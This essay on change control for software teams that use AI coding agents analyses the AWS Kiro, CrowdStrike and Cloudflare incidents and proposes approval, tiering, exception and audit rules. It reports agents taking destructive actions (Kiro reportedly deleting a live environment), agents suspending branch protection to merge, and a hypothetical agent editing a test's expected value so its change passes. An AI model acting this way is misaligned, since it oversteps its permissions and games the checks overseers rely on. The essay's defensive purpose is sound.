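The best-known incident involving a coding agent's permissions happened at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, though Amazon disputes most of the story. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to a system customers use. According to the newspaper, as relayed by The Decoder, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

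Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption was brief, without giving its length, and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer contacted the company about the disruption, and it called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

Despite the argument, both accounts imply that someone or something could make a destructive change to a live system without a second person's agreement. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but says that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) caused the problem and that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or with a person typing commands. It later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that at least some access had not required it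 before.

Amazon is probably right that the permission was the root cause. But an engineer with too much access might never use it, or might stop before deleting a live environment, whereas an agent may treat deletion as an ordinary way to start over. Neither Amazon's statement nor the press reports include a log of the session, so it is unknown whether Kiro did this because of a flaw in the agent or an unclear instruction. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the settings, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

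The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents make worse decisions than people, but decent evidence about exceptions. A mistake in the settings let this role bypass a second person, just as a deliberate exemption would have, though nobody seems to have intended it.

### CrowdStrike's fast route

The two largest recent failures of this kind, neither of which involved coding agents, happened at companies that had strict checks for software changes and a faster route for configuration changes.

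CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating that software. One is to release a new version of the program, called the sensor. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on each new version, installs it on its own machines, then releases it to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

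The other route carries what the company calls Rapid Response Content, data that tells the sensor which patterns of behaviour to look for. An automated validator checked each update before publication, but the company did not release the updates in stages, and customers could not hold them back. The company reasoned that attackers change their methods quickly and that this content is configuration, not code.

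On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two such updates. One contained faulty data, which the validator passed because of a bug in the validator itself. When the sensor tried to use the data, it read memory outside the permitted area and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't restart the machines that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

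CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of update in March, and four earlier updates of the same type had worked. It lists those successes, along with its trust in the validator, among its reasons for releasing the July updates. But four successes are very weak evidence that the route was safe. If one update in ten were faulty, four in a row would still work about 66% of the time.

The July update wasn't urgent either. CrowdStrike released it "as part of regular operations" to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The company had built the fast route to respond to threats but also used it for routine work. Delaying the update by an hour would probably have done customers very little harm.

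CrowdStrike promised to release this content gradually, starting with a small group of machines, and to give customers more control over when they receive it. By 6 August, less than three weeks after the failure, it had added further deployment stages and acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). These safeguards were evidently practical, but the company had not considered them necessary for this class of change.

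### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Its new software versions had to pass several gates before serving traffic worldwide, starting with a release to the company's own employees, but configuration changes could reach the whole network within seconds. This difference contributed to two outages in less than three weeks.

The outage of 18 November 2025 began with a file that one of Cloudflare's systems generated automatically. The file listed traits for detecting bots, and the system sent a new copy to every machine in the network every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions made the query behind this file return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it could accept at most 200. When the list exceeded that limit, the software crashed and websites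 returned errors. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

A file every five minutes comes to 288 a day, or about 105,000 a year. Nobody could approve each one by hand. Even if only one file in 100,000 is faulty, the network gets about one bad file a year. A program could have checked the length of every file, and a staged release would have limited a bad one to a few machines.

Cloudflare afterwards promised to check its own generated files as strictly as user input. Its software had checked files from the company's own automation less strictly than input from customers, which is a privileged exception based on where a change comes from.

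On 5 December, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released the protective change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a second change, made through the system that updates the entire network at once.

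Turning it off exposed an error that had been in the code for years. The change reached the whole network within a minute, and two minutes later automated alerts led staff to declare an incident. Websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves were failing, and the outage lasted 25 minutes. The engineers had followed their standard procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had applied it to a rule of this type before.

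The urgent security fix had therefore gone through the careful route, while a housekeeping change took the fast one. As at CrowdStrike, people judged that change by what it was supposed to do, and by that measure it was harmless.

These incidents show that a fault on a fast route can reach everyone before a person could react, so a low fault rate is much less reassuring than it would be for a staged release. They don't show that changes on fast routes are more likely to be faulty than changes that pass every gate, because companies publish long accounts of failures and seldom mention the thousands of configuration changes that work.

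### The need for urgent fixes

One objection to banning exceptions is that a team will sometimes be unable to merge an urgent fix. If a bug is exposing customers' records and a required test is broken, insisting on the test would leave the records exposed for longer.

Cloudflare's experience also supports this objection. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for avoiding further outages, the company admits that its own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed in both incidents. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on a service that was down.

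The company responded by restricting routine changes and making emergency ones easier. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* report on the finished work, most internal configuration changes now go out in stages and roll back automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare had concluded that instant changes to the whole network were often useful but rarely necessary. It also created backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services and held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

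The report also suggests that the exception lasted so long because each team had to do considerable work to set up staged configuration releases, and not all of them did. If the normal route is slow or awkward, people will keep finding reasons to use the exception. Cloudflare later built a shared tool, Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it gradually by default.

Staging doesn't have to delay a security update by much. Suppose a company sends the update to 1% of machines, waits ten minutes, sends it to 10%, waits another ten and then sends it to the rest. The last customers get it 20 minutes late. If the update crashes computers and the company stops the rollout within the first ten minutes, 99% of machines never receive it.

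Gradual rollout of every configuration file may not be worthwhile for a small company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* points out that it takes a lot of work, slows development and has no visible benefit when it succeeds. A firm with one server also cannot update just 1% of its network. Such a firm can reasonably accept the fast route for its own settings because a bad change affects few people, but that does not justify letting an agent use the route unsupervised.

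An emergency procedure also depends on emergencies being rare. When people declare two a month, the team can review each one the next morning. But if agents can declare emergencies and classify 1% of 6,000 weekly changes as urgent, the team has 60 emergency changes a week to review afterwards, four times as many as its engineer can handle.

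## Rules for change control in teams that use AI

A team that wants to limit exceptions and emergency changes has to do so within the audit and security standards it already follows. Most of these standards allow more automation than a rule requiring two people on every change would.

### What the standards require

| Standard | Must a person review the code? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | No | a controlled process for authorising, testing and approving changes |
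| SLSA, Source Level 4 | Yes | two people agree to the final revision, with an exception for some bots |
| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, version 1.1 (2022) | No | review by a person, analysis by a tool, or both, as the organisation decides |
| PCI DSS, version 4.0.1 (2024) | No | review by people or tools, and documented approval by authorised parties |

Under PCI DSS, which covers companies that handle payment cards, a company that chooses manual review must use a reviewer who knows secure coding and did not write the code, and its management must approve the result. Some organisations set stricter rules, such as Stanford University, whose *Change Control Policy* for systems that handle card data requires management signoff for each change.

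AICPA, the American accountants' institute, publishes the SOC 2 criteria. Each criterion has "points of focus" that describe what a good control usually includes. For CC8.1, AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) lists a process for approving changes before they take effect and another for urgent changes, and neither mentions a human reviewer. A company doesn't need a control for every point of focus, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023).

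In 2022, the AICPA revised the points of focus without changing the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). One addition concerns separation of duties. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarises it as ensuring that no one can approve or test their own work. This leaves open whether one agent session may approve another's work.

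Auditors may expect more than the text of the criterion requires. *Software Development*, guidance from the audit firm Sensiba, calls for at least one independent person to check and approve each change once a company serves large business customers. The same firm's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)* accepts other methods, such as approving each release before deployment or keeping developers out of production. It treats alerts alone as a last resort for small organisations. A company can probably merge some changes without human approval under SOC 2, but it should agree this with its auditor first.

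The criteria will also change soon. In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the next version to cover AI. Separate AICPA proposals from 2026 concern how auditors work rather than the criteria, but Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* suggests they could lead auditors to examine the reliability of evidence more closely.

SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, has the strictest rule of the four. Level 4 of its *Source* requirements says two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to each change on a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers, so when an agent uploads a change, two people have to review it. On a strict reading, Maya's request to the agent doesn't count as agreement because she made it before the code existed, but she can still be one of the two reviewers.

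SLSA lets an organisation give a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot a perpetual exception. The definition requires that the organisation has authorised the robot to act in explicitly defined contexts. A general coding agent fits this definition poorly because it attempts whatever its prompt describes.

SLSA also requires controls to be enforced continuously. If a revision enters the branch while a control is off, the team can claim that control only from a new starting point. This would apply even to a ten-second suspension to merge one change, like the one agents made at Bashi AI.

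### Agent identities and approvals by named people

The first rule is to give each agent its own account and keep people's credentials out of its reach, for example by running agents on machines that hold no developer's login. Supporters of equal checks can accept this because the agent's changes still go through the same checks as everyone else's, and supporters of stricter checks get an account whose permissions they can limit. The extra work is mostly administrative, since somebody has to create the accounts, replace their credentials regularly and close unused ones.

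A separate account doesn't stop an agent from approving changes. Manji points out that on GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The second rule therefore has to govern which approvals count. He proposes a code owners file that lists only people, with an owner's approval required for every merge, so agents' approvals don't count. The code owners file needs a catch-all line, because changes to files without a listed owner don't require an owner's approval.

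Giving agents separate accounts can also remove a safeguard, because Maya could then approve a change that she asked her agent to make. GitHub prevents this only for its own agent. A team that runs other agents could require two approvals for each change an agent makes and count Maya's as one of them. This satisfies the two-person rule in SLSA, and the only extra work is Maya's review, which she should be doing anyway.

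GitHub sets the number of approvals by branch, so the team would need its own required check, or a tool such as policy-bot, to apply this rule to agents' accounts. The team should keep the delay small, or developers will go back to running agents under their own names.

### Control of the gate, CI files and tests

The third rule is that no agent may edit or suspend the gate. This is supported by SOC 2 criterion CC6.3, quoted in Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, which states that a company should consider least privilege and separation of duties when it grants access. An account that can both merge changes and rewrite the merge rules is a weakness whether an agent or a person uses it, so the rule should also cover developers' everyday accounts. In a team of three, the one administrator may need a second login just for changing settings.

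Dismissing a review is a less obvious way to control what gets merged. Until recently, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could dismiss a review that blocked a merge, according to the newsletter Main Branch. A team can now name the people, teams or apps allowed to do so. Without that list, an agent with write access could dismiss a review that blocks its own change.

A fourth rule assigns named owners to CI workflows, test settings, build scripts and the owners file itself. This check is stricter, but it depends on the file rather than the author, so supporters of equal checks shouldn't object. It also adds little work, since agents submit few CI changes.

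Tests are harder to protect by requiring an owner's review, because most new features come with tests and a large share of all changes would go to the same few people. A team could instead let anyone add tests and involve an owner only when a change edits or removes an existing one. A required check can look for these cases by running the tests from main against the new code. If an original test fails but its edited version passes, the change has altered something the team used to expect. The check should also list deleted tests, since the removal of a test that still passes would otherwise go unnoticed.

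Using two test runs roughly doubles the machine time spent on testing, though they can happen side by side. It will also raise some false alarms. For instance, when a developer renames a function, every old test that calls it will fail.

### Tiers and staged release

The fifth rule sorts changes by how much harm a mistake could do and how quickly the team could undo it. The next table shows how many people must agree to a change, including the author. For an agent's change, the requester's approval replaces the author's.

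| | Quick to undo | Slow or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | automated checks only | two people |
| Serious harm | two people and a staged release | three people and a staged release |

A new colour for a button belongs in the lowest tier, and a script that deletes old customer accounts belongs in the highest. Supporters of lighter checks get unreviewed merges, but only where a mistake would do little harm. File paths should set the minimum tier. A classifier may then raise a change to a higher tier but never lower it, so a classifier's mistake can't remove a reviewer from the payment code. The drawback is that harmless edits to that code still wait for a person.

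An automatic rollback program withdraws a staged release if errors rise. How well this works depends on how much traffic the new version gets. Suppose a site handles 100 requests a second, of which one in 1,000 normally fails, and a faulty new version raises that rate to one in 100. Sending the new version 1% of traffic for ten minutes gives it 600 requests. A faulty version would produce about six failures, compared with 0.6 from a sound one. A program that rolls back at four failures would catch the faulty version about 85% of the time and wrongly reject a sound one about 0.3% of the time.

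A site with ten requests a second would send only 60 requests to the new version in ten minutes, so the same rule would almost never catch the fault. The site would need to run the stage for 100 minutes or send more of its traffic to the new version. However much traffic the new version received, the rule would miss a fault that causes no errors, such as an invoice with the wrong total.

### A procedure for exceptions

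Some changes will still have to skip a gate. VirtusLab's *Compliance gates in CI*, a consultancy's guide, sets out a simple procedure. A developer labels the change to request an exception, and a named owner approves or refuses within 24 hours. The gate then lets the change through and logs it, and the team follows up within 48 hours. A fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
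| Reason | a currency test fails whenever an outside service is slow |
| Owner | Daniel |
| Scope | that test only, on at most three changes to the help pages |
| Expiry | Friday at 17:00 |
| Later review | Maya, by the following Tuesday |

The owner of an exception should be one person, because a reminder sent to a whole team is easy to ignore. Someone else should do the later review. The scope has to specify the rule that the change may skip. On GitHub, this means keeping a separate ruleset for the rules the team expects to waive.

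Exceptions should expire automatically. If a program removes the permission on Friday at 17:00, a forgotten exception leads to a blocked merge and a complaint, whereas an exception without an end date can stay open for years. The program needs control over the gate, so the team should keep it small and guard its code as closely as the CI files.

This is stricter than SLSA, which allows perpetual exceptions for trusted robots. Even those exceptions are worth renewing every few months, because the reason for them may disappear. For example, the exception that let Copilot's agent skip signed commits was no longer needed for that purpose within five months.

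### How a cap ties automation to review capacity

The last part of the procedure is a cap on open exceptions. An exception stays open until a named person has reviewed the change merged under it. When the number of open exceptions reaches the cap, automated merging stops until someone closes one. People can still make emergency fixes and merge changes that pass every gate.

The number of exceptions used so far always equals the number reviewed plus the number still open. If the team never allows more than *C* open exceptions, then apart from emergencies

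exceptions used ≤ exceptions reviewed + *C*

In the long run, a team can't use exceptions faster than people review them, so if agents' changes often need exceptions, the speed of review limits how fast agents can merge.

The cap on open exceptions should be the number a reviewer can clear before the deadline for later review. For a reviewer who handles three exceptions each working day and has two days for each, the cap should be six. In the earlier example, the team merged 6,000 changes a week with a 2% exception rate, or 24 exceptions each working day. It would reach that cap in less than a third of the first day. After that, it could merge only about 750 changes a week at the same exception rate. To merge all 6,000, it would have to lower the rate to 0.25%.

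Google's reliability engineers use something similar, called an error budget. Once a service has had as many failures as its team agreed to tolerate, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. In both cases, the team agrees on the stopping point beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to ship.

A cap on open exceptions can tempt reviewers to close them without reading them, so someone should re-examine a few closed ones each month. Managers who want more output will ask for a higher cap, so the person who decides shouldn't be responsible for the output target. Stopping automatic merges when the cap is reached also delays harmless changes, including security updates from bots, which people then have to merge by hand.

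A bot that needs an exception every day would soon reach the cap on exceptions, and its work doesn't belong in the exception log. The team should either make the bot pass the gate or openly put its changes in the lowest tier, with checks suited to them.

### Four changes under these rules

Suppose a web shop follows these rules, and Dependabot proposes moving a library from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2. The shop's written policy lets minor releases of listed libraries merge without a person's approval once the tests pass, a malware check finds nothing and the release has been public for seven days. People approved this class of change when they wrote the policy, and the shop can show that policy to its SOC 2 auditor. If the release fixes a known security hole, Daniel can approve it at once rather than leave the hole open for a week. Two people must approve any update to a library that handles payments,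 whatever the version number. The shop accepts that a malicious release could still get in if nobody notices it within the week.

Next, Maya asks an agent to write a feature that lets customers download all their invoices in one file. A missing permission check would leak customers' data, and no rollback can undo a leak, so three people must approve the change. The agent opens the pull request from its own account, and Maya approves it. Daniel, who owns the billing code, tries to download one customer's invoices while logged in as another, then gives the second approval. A colleague who handles security gives the third. The shop releases the feature to its own staff first. The change would have needed approval from the same three people if Maya had written the code herself.

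The third change is meant to make the shipping calculator faster. An existing test checks that a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms costs £9. The agent's new code puts that parcel in the next price band and returns £14, so the agent changes the expected price in the test to £14, and every test in the pull request passes. The check that runs main's tests against the new code fails, so the change needs approval from the owner of the shipping tests. She reads Maya's original request, sees that it was about speed and not prices, and rejects the change. If Maya had asked for a new price band, the same edit would have been correct and the owner could have approved it quickly.

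In the fourth case, customers start seeing each other's orders at two in the morning. Maya, who is on call, first tries to switch off the feature or return to an earlier version, since neither requires unreviewed code. Closing the order page would also stop the leak and give her time to follow the normal process. Suppose none of these is possible. An agent finds the fault and writes a one-line fix, but a required browser test is down for an unrelated reason.

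Maya, unlike the agent, can declare an emergency. She records the reason, limits the exception to this pull request and this test, and sets it to expire at four o'clock. If Daniel answers his phone, he approves the fix before it's merged. If he doesn't, Maya's exception also covers the missing approval, and he reviews the change by the deadline. The release still goes to a few machines first, for one minute instead of ten. The cap doesn't block Maya's exception, but the exception counts towards it, so agents may be able to merge less in the morning.

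Approving urgent changes quickly and reviewing them fully afterwards is an old practice. FFIEC's *Emergency Modifications*, from an archived handbook for US bank examiners, describes shortened approval for urgent changes, with testing beforehand where possible and detailed evaluation as soon as possible afterwards. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from a change that nobody approved.

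### Recomputing compliance from the records

To find out whether people followed these rules, a team can turn Manji's test of each merge into a regular audit, which uses the platform's records and not its current settings:

1. List every commit on main and on the production branch, and match each one to a merged pull request. A commit with no match went in directly.
2. Apply the test to each merge. Count approvals only from the people whom the rules allow to approve that change, and fetch every run of the required check, including reruns.
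3. Match each failure to an exception record. A failure without a record is a violation, and so is an exception that went past its expiry or review deadline.
4. Report the results for each branch separately, and read a sample of the changes that passed.

In the second step, the auditor needs to request every attempt at a check, because GitHub's API returns only the latest by default. Otherwise, a check that failed before the merge and passed on a later rerun would appear only as a pass. The audit also rejects skipped checks, which GitHub's own gate accepts.

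The audit takes few resources to run, since Manji's needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub. The team should repeat it at least monthly, before Claude Code deletes the session transcripts that help to explain violations. Someone who doesn't direct the agents should run it. VirtusLab also recommends that every gate log the version of the policy it applied. Otherwise an auditor may know that a check called "test" passed in March, but not what it tested then.

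The audit also depends on the first two rules, because the records can't show who made a decision if agents can use people's accounts.

### When more approval makes things worse

The best-known evidence against extra approvals, which a team worried about AI-generated code may want to add, comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that teams that needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers in delivering software. It found no evidence that their changes failed less often. DORA's explanation was that slow approval leads teams to save up work and release it in large batches, which are riskier and harder to repair.

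DORA also found that people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to belong to a top-performing team. This is a reason to write the rules down, even where they are strict.

These are correlations in survey answers. A company with frequent outages may set up an approval board because of them, which would make boards look harmful even if they helped a little. The finding also concerns approval by people outside the team and predates coding agents, so it isn't evidence against review by a colleague who knows the code. But it counts against sending every AI-assisted change to a few senior engineers, as Amazon reportedly planned, since they would be unfamiliar with much of the code and would soon have a backlog.

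DORA estimated in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. DORA suspected in 2024 that AI had made changes larger. If that explains the instability, limiting the size of changes addresses the cause more directly than adding another approval.

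Extra paperwork can also become a formality. VirtusLab warns that a gate that only checks for an "AI-Model" field will accept "yes" as the value. It also advises against introducing several blocking gates at once, because developers come to resent all of them when many changes are suddenly blocked.

### Which rules teams have tried

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts for agents | in use for GitHub's hosted agent; only planned at Bashi AI |
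| Approvals only from owners who are people | proposed by Manji, who had not yet tried it |
| No agent authority over the gate | also only proposed there, after agents had suspended protection |
| Running main's tests against changed tests | a proposal with no published trial |
| Tiers by risk | in use at Anthropic and Intercom, which report good results about themselves |
| Staged release | long-established; Cloudflare extended it to configuration after two outages |
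| Exception records with deadlines | proposed by VirtusLab; banks have long had similar rules for emergencies |
| Cap on open exceptions | a proposal with no published trial |
| Audit recomputed from records | run once, by Manji, who found merges that broke the company's rule |

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that compared teams with and without a given rule, so a team that adopts the whole set is partly guessing. To guess less, it can follow VirtusLab's advice and run a new gate for 30 days in report-only mode, in which the gate records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. The team then knows how many changes would have waited, and can fix a badly written rule before it delays anyone. The cap doesn't need a trial month if last month's log records when each exception began and when someone reviewed it, because the team can use those times to calculate how often a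 cap of six would have stopped its agents.
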